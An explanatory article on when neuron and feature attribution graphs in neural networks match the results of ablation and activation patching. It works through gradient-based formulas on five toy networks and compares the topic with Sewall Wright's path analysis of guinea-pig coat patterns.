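# When neuron attribution graphs reflect the computation a network performs

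## What an attribution graph says and how it can be wrong

An attribution graph is a diagram of the computation inside an artificial neural network, drawn to explain how the network arrived at a particular output. Its nodes stand for parts of the network, and the number on each arrow is the amount that one node contributed to another. Such graphs are used in mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines as the study of a network's internal computations in relation to its behaviour. An arrow can be arithmetically correct and still mislead, because people read it as a prediction of what would happen if the node at its tail were changed. Researchers can check this prediction by changing the node and running the network again.

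### The parts of a network

A neural network is a calculation on lists of numbers, built from units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and later layers take their inputs from earlier ones. Training sets the weights, but the activations also depend on the network's input. A gradient is the rate at which one quantity in the network changes when another changes very slightly. If raising A by 0.01 raises B by 0.007, the gradient of B with respect to A is 0.7.

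Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each one, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. It is a running sum of the token's starting values and whatever the layers have added so far, and it does no processing of its own. Attention layers move information from one token's stream to another's, and a set of numbers called the attention pattern determines how much comes from each token. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, is a block of ordinary neurons that works on each token separately.

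Each layer adds its output to a sum that later layers read, so something written in layer 3 can reach layer 20 unchanged. Elhage and colleagues multiply the weights along such a route to get a single "virtual weight" between the two layers. Many attribution graphs use these virtual weights to build their arrows.

### The four claims in an arrow

An arrow from node A to node B marked 2.1 means that A contributed 2.1 to B on the input the network was given. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) defines this number as A's activation multiplied by a virtual weight. By construction, the numbers on all the arrows into B add up to B's input.

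Readers usually want more than bookkeeping, and some papers promise it. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025), for example, describes its arrows as "high-attribution causal pathways". To accept the arrow in that causal sense is to accept four claims:

1. A and B are the right units for describing the computation.
2. A influences B directly, without a third node in between.
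3. The influence has the size 2.1.
4. The influence would persist if someone changed A.

Neurons are the obvious choice of unit because the network contains them, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. An arrow between two such neurons may be exact and still have no meaning that a person could put into words. A common explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, the idea that a network encodes more concepts than it has neurons, so it must spread each concept over many of them. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis for large language models.

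Many researchers therefore use features as nodes. A feature is a learned unit, usually a direction in the space of activations, that is used in place of neurons. Ameisen and colleagues get their features from a transcoder, a wide and sparsely active network trained to predict the output of the MLPs. They then replace the MLPs with the transcoder, and the graph describes this replacement model. The nodes are easier to interpret, but the replacement model may reach the same outputs through a different computation. The transcoder also reproduces the activations imperfectly, and the part it misses appears in the graph as "error nodes", which have arrows going out and none coming in.

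### Changing a node and rerunning the network

The other three claims concern what A does to B, and researchers test them in two basic ways. Ablation sets a node to a baseline value, such as zero or the node's average, and reruns the network. Activation patching replaces the node's activation with one recorded on another input and reruns the network from there. For instance, researchers could insert an activation from "The key is" into a run on "The keys are" and see whether the model's preference moves towards the singular verb.

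The direct effect of A on B is the effect with all intermediate nodes held fixed, while the total effect includes every path from A to B. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, illustrates the difference with a birth-control pill that may cause thrombosis. The pill also prevents pregnancy, and pregnancy itself raises the risk of thrombosis, so the total effect can be smaller than the direct effect or even have the opposite sign. In a network, suppose A adds 2.1 to B and also activates a node C, which subtracts 1.5 from B. Ablating A and letting the rest of the network respond lowers B by only 0.6. An arrow from A to B marked 2.1 correctly gives the direct effect, but a reader would be wrong to expect B to fall by that much after the ablation.

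In a nonlinear system, the direct effect also depends on the values at which one holds the intermediates. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only in the presence of aspirin. The drug has no direct effect if aspirin is held at its untreated level, which is none, but it has one if aspirin is held at a normal dose. Networks are nonlinear, so a direct effect in a network must also be stated with the values at which the intermediates were held. Ameisen and colleagues, for instance, hold the attention patterns at the values they had on the original input, so the arrows in their graphs don't show any influence A has on B by changing where attention takes its information from.

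Read causally, an arrow is a prediction about a run that has not taken place. The rerun is the standard for judging the arrow because it carries out that run. Pearl points out that measuring some direct effects in medicine would require testing the same people twice, once with the treatment and once without, which is rarely feasible. A network can process the same input twice with one activation changed, so any difference downstream comes from the change.

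An experiment that tests an attribution graph has to be run on the original network. *DifFRACT* (2026), which builds attribution graphs for an image generator, explains that a replacement model agrees by definition with the graph extracted from it, so an experiment on the replacement could never expose a mistake about the original. Tools for such experiments are readily available. The open-source package *circuit-tracer* calculates a graph's direct effects and lets users set features to arbitrary values and observe the output.

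Rerunning the network with a node ablated can also mislead. If two nodes do the same job in parallel, ablating one may change very little even though it contributed. Ameisen and colleagues often found mechanisms working in parallel, so they regard strict necessity as too narrow a test of importance.

### How large, and for how long

The number on an arrow measures a contribution relative to a baseline, even if the baseline isn't stated. Suppose A's activation is 3 and its weight to B is 0.7. Compared with zero, A contributes 2.1. If A averages 2.9 over ordinary inputs, then compared with its average it contributes 0.07. Both figures are correct, but the first measures how much B would lose if A were zero, and the second measures how much B gains because A is above its average on this input.

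In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) measured how much less accurate an estimate can become when it is designed for a different intervention from the one used to test it. The experiment used flyvis, a model of the fruit fly's visual system whose wiring follows the anatomy of the real fly. The model has 604 classes of connection, few enough for Dhawan to intervene on every one and measure its effect. The intervention replaced the current through a connection with its average over a separate set of movies. A gradient-based estimate designed for that replacement had a rank correlation of 0.872 with the measured effects, while an estimate designed for replacement by zero had a rank correlation of 0.126.

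The mismatched estimate could still pick out the connections with large effects, scoring 0.933 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, against 0.970 for the matched estimate. The wrong baseline therefore made it only slightly harder to identify which connections matter, but it greatly distorted the overall ranking by size. Some of that ranking concerns effects close to zero, whose order Dhawan declines to interpret.

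Gradients introduce another error because they describe the effects of very small changes, and an ablation is often a large one. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) mentions the case of saturated attention. Suppose an attention head, one of the parallel units of an attention layer, attends almost entirely to a single token. Slightly changing the node responsible for this hardly moves the attention pattern, so the gradient is close to zero and the arrow is faint. But removing the node altogether may shift the attention to other tokens. Gradient-based arrows through such a head therefore tend to understate the effect of ablation.

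This leads to the claim that the influence would persist if someone changed A. Li (2026) tested this claim on small language models in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a weighted sum of a few learned features. The kind Li studied scores every feature, keeps the highest-scoring ones (16 out of 32,768 in one public set) and sets the rest to zero. The usual attribution graph predicts the effect of an intervention by assuming that the next layer's selection of features stays the same. When Li set one feature at a time to zero, that selection changed in 74 to 89% of cases across five public pairs of autoencoders.

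This made the arrows much less accurate. On one pair, the graph's median error in predicting the next layer's features was 0.739, on a scale where 0 is exact and predicting no change scores 1. Repeating the selection with the predicted scores reduced the error to 0.121. The selection changed less often under smaller interventions, in 19 to 25% of cases when Li reduced a feature by only a tenth. On a test of subject–verb agreement, however, the corrected graph predicted the change in the model's output less accurately than the uncorrected one, even though it gave a better account of the features.

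Interventions have supported the arrows in other graphs. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports 36,000 interventions on graphs of conversations, in which arrow weights agreed substantially with the observed effects. The effect almost always had the same sign as the arrow, and did so in at least 95% of cases on every graph. This result probably conflicts with Li's less than it seems to. The interventions covered only the 40 strongest arrows between layers in each graph, and the outcome was the target feature's score before any cutoff. Li's graphs also predicted the scores fairly well, and most of their error arose at the cutoff, where a small change in score switches a feature on or off.

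### Known wiring, uncertain summary

None of these failures comes from missing data, because anyone who has a network's files can read every weight and record every activation. The geneticist Sewall Wright, who drew path diagrams of heredity in the 1920s, had to worry about causes that nobody had measured. An attribution graph can also leave out parts of the network, but those parts can all be measured.

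A network's full calculation is exact but far too long to read. To summarize it in an attribution graph, researchers choose units, paths, a baseline and a set of inputs, and the uncertainty lies in this summary. Bushnaq and colleagues sharply distinguish attribution graphs from computational graphs, which give the steps for calculating the output. An attribution graph records how strongly each node influenced others on one occasion, and nobody could calculate the output from it without the original network.

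Barez and colleagues distinguish studies that trace how a network handled one query from studies that look for the parts behind a whole capability, which they define by a set of queries. An accurate graph for one input may not describe how the network handles another. Pooling over many inputs can produce a graph that describes none of them. For example, if A adds 2 to B on half of the inputs and subtracts 2 on the rest, the average effect is zero. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) notes that a graph pooled over positions in a text must include the same connections at every position, whether or not they matter there. Researchers can also read connections from the weights without using any inputs, but Ameisen and colleagues found large virtual weights between features that are never active together, and such connections have no effect in practice.

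Bushnaq and colleagues, who split a network's weights into components, propose a condition for combining explanations of single inputs into a general one. If the components that matter for one input and those that matter for another are switched on together, the network should still give about the same output on each input as before. Their own decomposition of a small language model meets this condition only in part. When they searched for harmful combinations among the components that supposedly did not matter, the worst ablation found after about 20 steps shifted the model's predictions by 0.83 on a standard measure of divergence, where 0 means no change. After 320 steps, the worst ablation shifted them by 40.2.

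### Two senses of faithfulness

Researchers call an explanation faithful when it reflects what the network does, but they have measured faithfulness in several ways that are not equivalent (*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, 2026). For attribution graphs, we need to distinguish two senses of faithfulness.

A circuit is a subset of a network's nodes and connections that supposedly carries out some behaviour. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) describes the usual aim as finding the smallest subset that explains the behaviour on a given task. Circuit faithfulness measures how much of the behaviour remains after one ablates everything outside the circuit, with a score of 1 meaning that all of it remains.

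An explanation is mechanistically faithful if it uses the same intermediate steps as the network. Ameisen and colleagues test this by making the same change in the replacement model and in the original and checking whether both respond alike.

An explanation can reproduce a network's outputs perfectly and still get its mechanism completely wrong. Bushnaq and colleagues construct an extreme case by inventing a separate component for every input in the training data, each chosen to give exactly the network's output on its own input. The resulting lookup table reproduces every output in the training data, but it can be built without looking inside the network. In a less contrived case, Dhawan found that degenerate sub-networks of flyvis could pass a test that checked only whether enough of the output remained.

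Conversely, a fragment of a graph can describe a real mechanism correctly but do badly on circuit faithfulness because it omits parts that the behaviour needs. Ameisen and colleagues leave such parts out on purpose when they draw simplified diagrams. For example, they leave out the features that register that a prompt is a maths problem. The model needs these features to do a sum, but they reveal little about how it adds.

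## Five small networks worked by hand

You can work out an ablation on paper when a network has only two or three nodes. This section compares the results with arrow weights calculated in three common ways. All three agree with ablation on the first network. Each of the other four networks isolates one reason why an arrow's weight can differ from the result of an ablation.

All the arrows lead to an output y, and the baseline is zero unless stated otherwise. A node's contribution is the current value of y minus the value of y after ablating the node, so a positive contribution means ablating the node lowers y. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

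### Three formulas for an arrow

Researchers use formulas because ablating every node of a large model takes too long. Each ablation needs its own run, and *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron nodes in the language model Chinchilla 70B on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

The cheapest formula estimates the ablation from the gradient. Let h be the node's activation and b its baseline. If y changed at a constant rate all the way from h to b, its value at the baseline would be

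y(b) ≈ y(h) + (b − h) × dy/dh

where dy/dh is the gradient at h. Rearranging gives the contribution:

y(h) − y(b) ≈ (h − b) × dy/dh

This is a first-order Taylor estimate. The method is fast because a single backward pass gives the gradients for every node. With a baseline of zero, the formula becomes activation times gradient. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, point out that multiplying an input by its gradient implicitly uses zero as the baseline.

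The gradient alone measures how much the output changes per unit of input, which can differ greatly from how much the input contributed. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two investments that grow by factors of 1.05 and 10. An extra dollar earns far more in the second. But if someone put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributed $105,000 to the final capital and the second only $10,000.

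The estimate goes wrong when the gradient changes on the way to the baseline. Suppose y = h² and h = 3. The gradient is 6, so the formula gives 18, but ablating h removes only 9. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error as half the second derivative (the curvature) times the square of the change, plus a remainder. Here the second derivative is 2 and the change is 3, which accounts for the whole error of 9. In language models, they found that most of the curvature comes from the layers after the node and is almost uncorrelated with the curvature of the node's own activation function. A researcher who looks only at the node therefore learns little about how far to trust its arrow.

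Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, replace the gradient at h with its average along the straight line from the baseline to h. They call the result integrated gradients:

(h − b) × ∫₀¹ y′(b + t(h − b)) dt

Here y′ is the gradient at each point along the line. The average gradient multiplied by the change in h equals the change in y, so the result is exact for a single node. When y = h², the gradient rises steadily from 0 to 6 as h goes from 0 to 3. Its average is 3, and 3 × 3 gives the correct 9. The method takes more computing because it needs between 20 and 300 gradient calculations.

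With several nodes, the result depends on which of them move. In the original method, all the inputs move from their baselines together, and their contributions always add up to the total change in y. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to adapt the method to nodes inside a network. Some move the network's inputs, which changes all the nodes at once. Another moves one node and leaves the rest of the input unchanged. Moving one node by itself gives exactly the same result as ablating it alone, so the calculations below move the nodes together.

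The third formula multiplies the activation by a gradient calculated with some nonlinear parts frozen at their current values. An attention layer multiplies the information it moves by its attention weights, so it is linear in that information if the weights stay constant. Normalisation layers divide the residual stream by a measure of its size, so they are also linear if the divisor stays constant. Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention weights and the divisors, and block the paths through the original MLPs. The remaining gradient is the virtual weight in their graphs.

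Freezing can also help with smooth activation functions. One of these, SiLU, multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1 that grows with the input. At an input of 2, the factor is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. Freezing the factor gives a contribution of 1.76, which is exactly how much the output falls when the input is set to zero. Using the ordinary gradient gives 2.18. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the language model GPT-2 Large, rules of this kind raised the correlation between estimated and measured effects of MLP outputs from 0.006 to 0.956. Freezing makes no difference for ReLU, because the frozen factor is 1 or 0, the same as its gradient.

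The table lists the contributions of h₁ and h₂, in that order, in the five networks. The last row covers only h₁, and its larger figure is h₁'s contribution with h₂ held fixed.

| Network | One node ablated | Both ablated | Activation times gradient | Integrated gradients | Frozen gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: y = 3h₁ − h₂ | 6, −1 | 5 | 6, −1 | 6, −1 | 6, −1 |
| Saturation: y = 1 − ReLU(1 − h) | 1 | – | 0 | 1 | 0 |
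| Redundancy: y = 1 − ReLU(1 − h₁ − h₂) | 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| Gating: y = h₁ × h₂ | 6, 6 | 6 | 6, 6 | 3, 3 | 6, 0 |
| Cancellation: y = 5h₁ − h₂, h₂ = ReLU(5h₁) | 0 or 5 | 0 | 0 or 5 | 0 or 5 | 0 or 5 |

### Linear over the range

The first network has an input x and two nodes, h₁ = ReLU(2x) and h₂ = ReLU(x), and its output is y = 3h₁ − h₂. If x = 1, then h₁ is 2, h₂ is 1 and y is 5. The gradients of y with respect to h₁ and h₂ are 3 and −1, so the contributions are 6 and −1. Ablating h₁ lowers y from 5 to −1, a fall of 6. Ablating h₂ raises y to 6. Ablating both lowers y to 0, a fall of 5, which is the sum of the two contributions.

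All three formulas agree because the gradients are constant, so they are the same wherever they are measured and averaging doesn't change them. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves more generally that any attribution method on a linear model reduces to gradient times input if it meets three common requirements, one of which is that the contributions add up to the change in the output.

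The network contains two ReLUs, so it isn't linear everywhere. The arrow from x to y has a gradient of 5 at x = 1. With a baseline of zero, the gradient estimate of 5 is correct. With a baseline of −1, the estimate is 2 × 5 = 10, but y falls only from 5 to 0, because both ReLUs are off whenever x is negative. Integrated gradients give the correct value of 5, since the gradient is 0 for half of the path and 5 for the other half.

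### Saturation

In the second network, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − h) and h = 2. As h rises from 0, y rises with it until both reach 1, then y stays at 1. The gradient at h = 2 is therefore zero, and so is the arrow's weight. But setting h to zero takes y from 1 to 0, so the contribution measured by ablation is 1. The gradient is 1 over the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. Its average of 0.5, multiplied by 2, gives the correct contribution of 1.

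Sundararajan and colleagues use this function to argue against plain gradients. They require that if changing a single feature changes the output, that feature must get a nonzero contribution, and the gradient breaks this rule here by assigning h zero. The zero is still correct for small changes to h, because reducing h from 2 to any value above 1 leaves y unchanged.

Saturated attention has a similar cause. Softmax, the function that turns scores into attention weights, is almost flat where a weight is very small. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that a small weight α becomes large only after its score has risen by about log(1/α). For a weight of 0.01, that is a rise of about 4.6, which brings the weight to about 0.50, but the gradient at the starting point predicts an increase of less than 0.05.

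Kramár and colleagues correct for this by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using gradients only for the rest of the network. The same correction works on the toy network. Ablating h raises the ReLU's output from 0 to 1, and y falls by 1 for every unit of that output, so h's contribution is 1.

A second-order correction doesn't work here. Zhang and Wang use the second derivative at the current activation to flag unreliable estimates and correct them. By their convention, they would flag this node because its first estimate is zero, but its second derivative at h = 2 is also zero, so the correction would add nothing. The slope changes only at h = 1, and they assume a smoother function. Their alternative version, which takes several steps along the line, could detect this change.

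### Redundancy

In the third network, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − h₁ − h₂), with h₁ = h₂ = 1, and either node alone is enough to keep y at 1. Setting one node to zero therefore doesn't change y, and the gradient of y with respect to each node is also 0. Yet ablating both nodes takes y from 1 to 0. Shrikumar and colleagues use the same network to show that both gradients and single ablations can miss a cause.

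Integrated gradients moves both nodes from 0 to 1 together. Halfway along, their sum reaches 1 and y stops rising. Each node has a gradient of 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so each receives 0.5. These values add up to the effect of ablating both nodes, but neither matches the effect of ablating one node alone. If h₁ moves from 0 to 1 while h₂ stays at 1, the gradient for h₁ is 0 throughout, so its contribution is 0.

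No pair of numbers could match every ablation in this network. To match the single ablations, both contributions must be 0, but to match the joint ablation they must add up to 1. Ancona and colleagues point out more generally that a single number per feature can't capture nonlinear interactions. They also set pixels to zero in order of their contributions in a network that recognises handwritten digits, and saw a trade-off. The output changed faster at first when they ranked the pixels by single ablations, but after about 20 pixels it had changed more when they ranked them by integrated gradients. Their explanation is that many white pixels in the middle of the image mattered little individually but a lot together.

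### Gating

The fourth network computes y = h₁ × h₂, with h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 3. The output is 6, and setting either node to zero reduces it to 0. The gradient is 3 for h₁ and 2 for h₂, so activation times gradient gives 6 for each node. These attributions match the effect of ablating each node alone, but they sum to 12, twice the output.

Averaging the gradients as both nodes move from zero together divides the credit differently, giving each node 3. The gradient for h₁ rises from 0 to 3, averaging 1.5, and 1.5 × 2 = 3. The gradient for h₂ averages 1, and 1 × 3 = 3. Halving the gradients that pass through the product, as Arora and colleagues do, also gives 3 each.

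Freezing h₂ turns the network into y = 3h₁, so h₁ receives all 6 and h₂ receives nothing. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, prove that this happens in any product where one factor, the gate, is frozen, including in an attention layer when the attention weight is frozen. The gate still influences the output, since ablating h₂ would remove all of it. Freezing h₂ has the same effect as using its current value, 3, as its baseline. With that baseline for h₂ and a baseline of 0 for h₁, h₂ contributes nothing and h₁ contributes 6.

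Nothing in the formula h₁ × h₂ determines which node is the gate. If a researcher had frozen h₁ instead, h₂ would have received all 6. In a transformer the two factors usually have different roles, which makes the choice less arbitrary, but it still affects what the graph can reveal. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) gives an example from recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and use gates to control their memory. Coins brought a reward only after an event called "Moneybag", and the analysis detected this event when credit could flow through the gates. On standard networks of this kind, however, giving all the credit to the non-gate factor produced the most relevant results.

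The question of how to divide credit also arises without multiplication. Suppose y is the smaller of h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 3. Setting either node to zero removes the whole output of 1. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to h₁, because h₁ is the smaller node all along the line from zero to the actual values. Another method starts with both nodes at zero, sets them to their actual values one at a time, and averages each node's effect on y over both possible orders. It gives each node 0.5. The effects of the ablations are not in dispute, but Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of these two divisions seems somewhat subjective.

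### Cancellation

In the last network, h₁ affects the output both directly and through h₂. The output is y = 5h₁ − h₂, and h₂ = ReLU(5h₁). If h₁ = 1, then h₂ is 5 and y is 0. If we set h₁ to 0 and hold h₂ at 5, y falls from 0 to −5, so the direct effect of h₁ is 5. If we recompute h₂ instead, it also falls to 0 and y stays at 0, so the total effect is 0.

An attribution graph of this network would correctly show arrows of 5 from h₁ to y, 5 from h₁ to h₂, and −5 from h₂ to y.

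Each formula gives the total effect if the gradient passes through h₂, and the direct effect if it is blocked there. Arora and colleagues obtain direct effects by blocking gradients at the MLP layers in between, and total effects by letting them through. A researcher needs the direct effect to answer questions like the one Pearl quotes from an American court ruling on employment discrimination, which is whether the employer would have acted in the same way towards someone of a different race if "everything else had been the same". Predicting what a network will do after an ordinary ablation requires the total effect.

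When direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, a small error in either can also make the estimated total badly wrong. Suppose the direct effect is 5 and the indirect effect is −4.9, so the total is 0.1. If an estimate overstates the indirect effect by 2%, it becomes −4.998 and the estimated total falls to 0.002, fifty times too small. Kramár and colleagues identify this as a reason why gradient estimates overlook important nodes. To correct it, they block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the results, so that opposing effects can't cancel in every estimate. The worst omissions this corrected included two nodes whose direct effects were 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects.

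### Why a correct sum proves little

Sundararajan and colleagues use the term completeness for the property that contributions add up to the output, and they regard it as a sanity check on the accounting. The check is a single equation that many sets of contributions can satisfy, so passing it is not enough to make a set trustworthy. In the gating network, where the output is 6, contributions of 6 and 0 pass, and so do 3 and 3, or 100 and −94. Contributions of 6 and 6 correctly predict both single ablations but fail the check, because they add up to 12.

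*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) presents a method that also assigns contributions to a network's biases, the constants that its units add to their inputs. In the saturated network, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − h), with h = 2, this method assigns 1 to the first constant, 0 to the second and 0 to h. The contributions add up to the output of 1, but ablating h reduces the output to 0, so h's contribution does not predict the effect of ablating it.

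The same caution applies to graphs of language models. Ameisen and colleagues adjust their replacement model so that its activations and outputs exactly match the original model's on the prompt being studied. They compare the adjusted model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. Because the adjustment guarantees the match on that prompt, the match is not evidence of mechanistic faithfulness.

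Ancona and colleagues propose a stricter test that ablates many different groups of nodes. For every group of a given size, the nodes' contributions must add up to the effect of ablating that group. Completeness is the special case in which the group contains every node. Two nodes already allow three ablations (each node alone and both together), so two contributions can't in general match them all.

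### When the formulas agree with ablation

For a single node, the gradient estimate agrees with ablation if y changes at a nearly constant rate between the node's baseline and its actual value. Moving the baseline closer to the actual value can be enough to make the two agree. In the saturated network, ablating h to 1.5 instead of 0 leaves y unchanged, which matches the gradient estimate. If the rate varies, a gradient taken midway between the baseline and the actual value may be more accurate than one taken at the actual value. For y = h² and h = 3, with a baseline of 0, the midpoint gradient is 3, and multiplying it by h gives the correct contribution of 9. *Whose Effect Is It?* also finds that midpoint gradients come close to the measured effect of patching.

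Adding up contributions predicts the effect of a joint ablation only if the nodes do not interact. Each node's effect can still be nonlinear. Suppose y = h₁² + h₂², with h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 2. Ablating the nodes separately removes 1 and 4, ablating both removes 5, and integrated gradients also gives 1 and 4. Only activation times gradient fails, giving 2 and 8. Ancona and colleagues prove that if a model is linear, all the formulas they study match the effect of removing any group of features. Their argument for the converse assumes that a nonlinear model must contain two features that interact, and this sum of squares is a counterexample to that assumption. Ablation and integrated gradients can therefore agree on a nonlinear network as long as each node's effect is independent of the others.

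When nodes do interact, the size of the error depends on how far their values are from their baselines. In the gating network, the gradient estimates for the two nodes add up to 12, but the correct joint effect is 6. The difference is the interaction, which equals the product of the two changes, 2 × 3 = 6. If the baselines were 1 instead of 0, the changes would be 1 and 2, and the interaction would be only 2.

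The arrow and the ablation must also use the same baseline. In the gating network, the arrow for h₂ is 6 when calculated from a baseline of zero, but replacing h₂ with an average of 2.5 lowers y by only 1.

Finally, both must measure the same kind of effect, either direct or total. This also applies to freezing. To test whether an arrow calculated with frozen attention patterns is correct under that assumption, a researcher has to hold the patterns fixed during the rerun too.

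A successful ablation test doesn't prove that all these conditions hold. In the redundancy network, the gradient and the single ablation both give each node a contribution of 0, and only ablating the nodes together reveals the mistake. Checking for such interactions in a large network takes a lot of computation. Zhang and Wang note that the number of calculations grows with the square of the number of nodes, and 1,000 nodes form almost 500,000 pairs.

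## Sewall Wright's path analysis and the problems it met

The five small networks had known equations, so anyone could calculate what an ablation would do. Sewall Wright designed path analysis for systems that have unknown equations and can't be rerun. His path diagrams look much like attribution graphs, with arrows between variables and a number on each arrow. But Wright had to estimate the numbers from correlations, which measure how closely two quantities vary together on a scale from −1 to 1. The disputes about his method concern how much a researcher must already know to predict the effect of a change from such numbers.

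### Coat patterns in guinea pigs

In 1920 Wright wanted to know how much heredity and environment each contribute to the variation in guinea pigs' piebald coats. He couldn't tell from the correlation between two animals' coats, because it combines every connection between them. In *Wright's path analysis*, Dong (2024) reconstructs how Wright separated them.

In Wright's diagram, three arrows lead to each animal's coat pattern: one from its heredity (H), one from the environment it shared with its littermates before birth (E), and one from everything else (D), which Wright took to be mostly irregularity in development. Further arrows run from each parent's heredity to its germ cells, and from the germ cells to the offspring's heredity.

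The number on an arrow is a path coefficient. To define it, Wright imagined holding all the other causes constant and letting only this one vary as before. The coefficient is the standard deviation the effect would then have, divided by its actual standard deviation. If the causes are independent, the squares of their coefficients are their shares of the variance, so

h² + e² + d² = 1

Wright used a path-tracing rule to relate the coefficients to correlations. The correlation between two variables is found by multiplying the coefficients along each path that joins them, then adding up the products. A path may start by going backwards along arrows, but once it has gone forwards it can't go backwards again.

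Three paths join the coats of two littermates. One goes from the first animal's coat back through its heredity and a germ cell to the father, then forward through another germ cell to the second animal's heredity and coat. If b is the coefficient from a parent's heredity to a germ cell, and a is the coefficient from a germ cell to the offspring's heredity, this path contributes h × a × b × b × a × h. The path through the mother contributes the same amount, and the path through the shared environment contributes e × e. The correlation between littermates is therefore 2a²b²h² + e².

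Under random mating, Mendel's laws make a and b both equal to √½, so the correlation between littermates becomes h²/2 + e². The path from an animal's coat to a parent's coat gives a correlation of h × a × b × h, or h²/2. Wright now had three equations for three unknowns. The correlation between parents and offspring gives h², the correlation between littermates then gives e², and d² is the remainder.

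In a randomly mated group, Wright assigned 42.2% of the variance to heredity and 57.5% to development, which leaves 0.3% for the shared environment. By the formulas above, these shares correspond to correlations of 0.211 between parent and offspring and 0.214 between littermates. The share for the shared environment is small because littermates resembled each other only slightly more than they resembled their parents.

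The 57.5% is a remainder, because Wright did not measure irregularities in development. D therefore includes any influence that the rest of the diagram misses, much as error nodes do in an attribution graph. The diagram also assumes that heredity and environment don't interact. Dong notes that a gene's effect can depend on the environment. If it does, the diagram is wrong for the same reason that separate contributions failed to add up in the gating network.

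A path coefficient also differs from an arrow in a graph of one input because it describes variation in a population. If all the guinea pigs had identical genes, h would be 0, even though genes would still affect every coat.

### Niles's objection

Wright set out the method in general terms in 1921. *Eight Myths About Causality and Structural Equation Models* (Bollen and Pearl, 2012) quotes a passage in which he explained that the method combines knowledge of correlations with whatever the researcher knows about causes. Where the causes are uncertain, the researcher can use it to find "the logical consequences of any particular hypothesis".

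Henry Niles of Johns Hopkins University attacked the method in 1922. He followed the statistician Karl Pearson, who regarded causation as only perfect correlation. Niles thought the method's basic fallacy was to assume that anyone could draw, in advance, "a comparatively simple graphic system" that truly represented how the variables acted on one another. He argued that every cause has causes of its own, so a complete diagram would have to cover the whole universe. Denis and Legerski (2006) reproduce much of the exchange in *Causal Modeling and the Origins of Path Analysis*.

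Niles also gave examples where the method seemed to produce mathematically impossible coefficients. But as Dong points out, Niles had left the arrowheads off his diagrams, and the tracing rule depends on them. If X and Y both cause M, the path from X to Y goes forwards and then backwards, so it doesn't count and the predicted correlation is zero. If M causes both X and Y, the path does count. Niles later blamed the missing arrowheads on a draughtsman, but Dong finds this unconvincing because Niles's calculations contain the same mistake.

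In his 1923 reply, Wright denied making the "preposterous claim" that path coefficients provide a general formula for deducing causes. The method required prior knowledge of the causes, and he thought that in practice researchers could isolate part of the universe well enough to study it. Niles responded that he did not dispute the mathematics if one granted the assumptions, but he did not grant them.

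Wright had good grounds for his assumptions about the guinea pigs, because parents come before their offspring and Mendel's laws gave him two of the coefficients. His answer about isolating part of the universe was weaker, because he had no general rule for deciding when a diagram had left out too much. Dong finds such a rule in later work on causal models, which requires variables with no causes inside the diagram to be statistically independent of each other. A diagram can therefore leave out a cause that affects only one variable, independently of the rest, but leaving out a cause that affects two variables can distort the coefficient between them.

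### A cause left out of the diagram

Suppose X affects Y with a path coefficient of 0.3. Another variable, U, affects Y with a coefficient of 0.5, and the correlation between X and U is 0.6 because they share an earlier cause. By the tracing rule, the correlation between X and Y is

0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6

A researcher who has measured only X and Y will draw one arrow from X to Y and mark it 0.6, which is twice the effect of X. The extra 0.3 comes from U. If someone raises X by one unit by hand, U doesn't change and Y rises by only 0.3. A larger sample doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of 0.6 more precise.

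Measuring U solves the problem. The correlation between U and Y is 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.68. The coefficient of X with U held constant is (0.6 − 0.6 × 0.68) / (1 − 0.6²) = 0.3, which is correct.

The answer changes if X causes U, with a coefficient of 0.6 and everything else the same. All three correlations are unchanged, but raising X by hand now raises U as well, and Y rises by 0.6. The regression of Y on X alone then gives the correct total effect, and 0.3 is the direct effect. A researcher has to know whether U comes before or after X to choose the right number.

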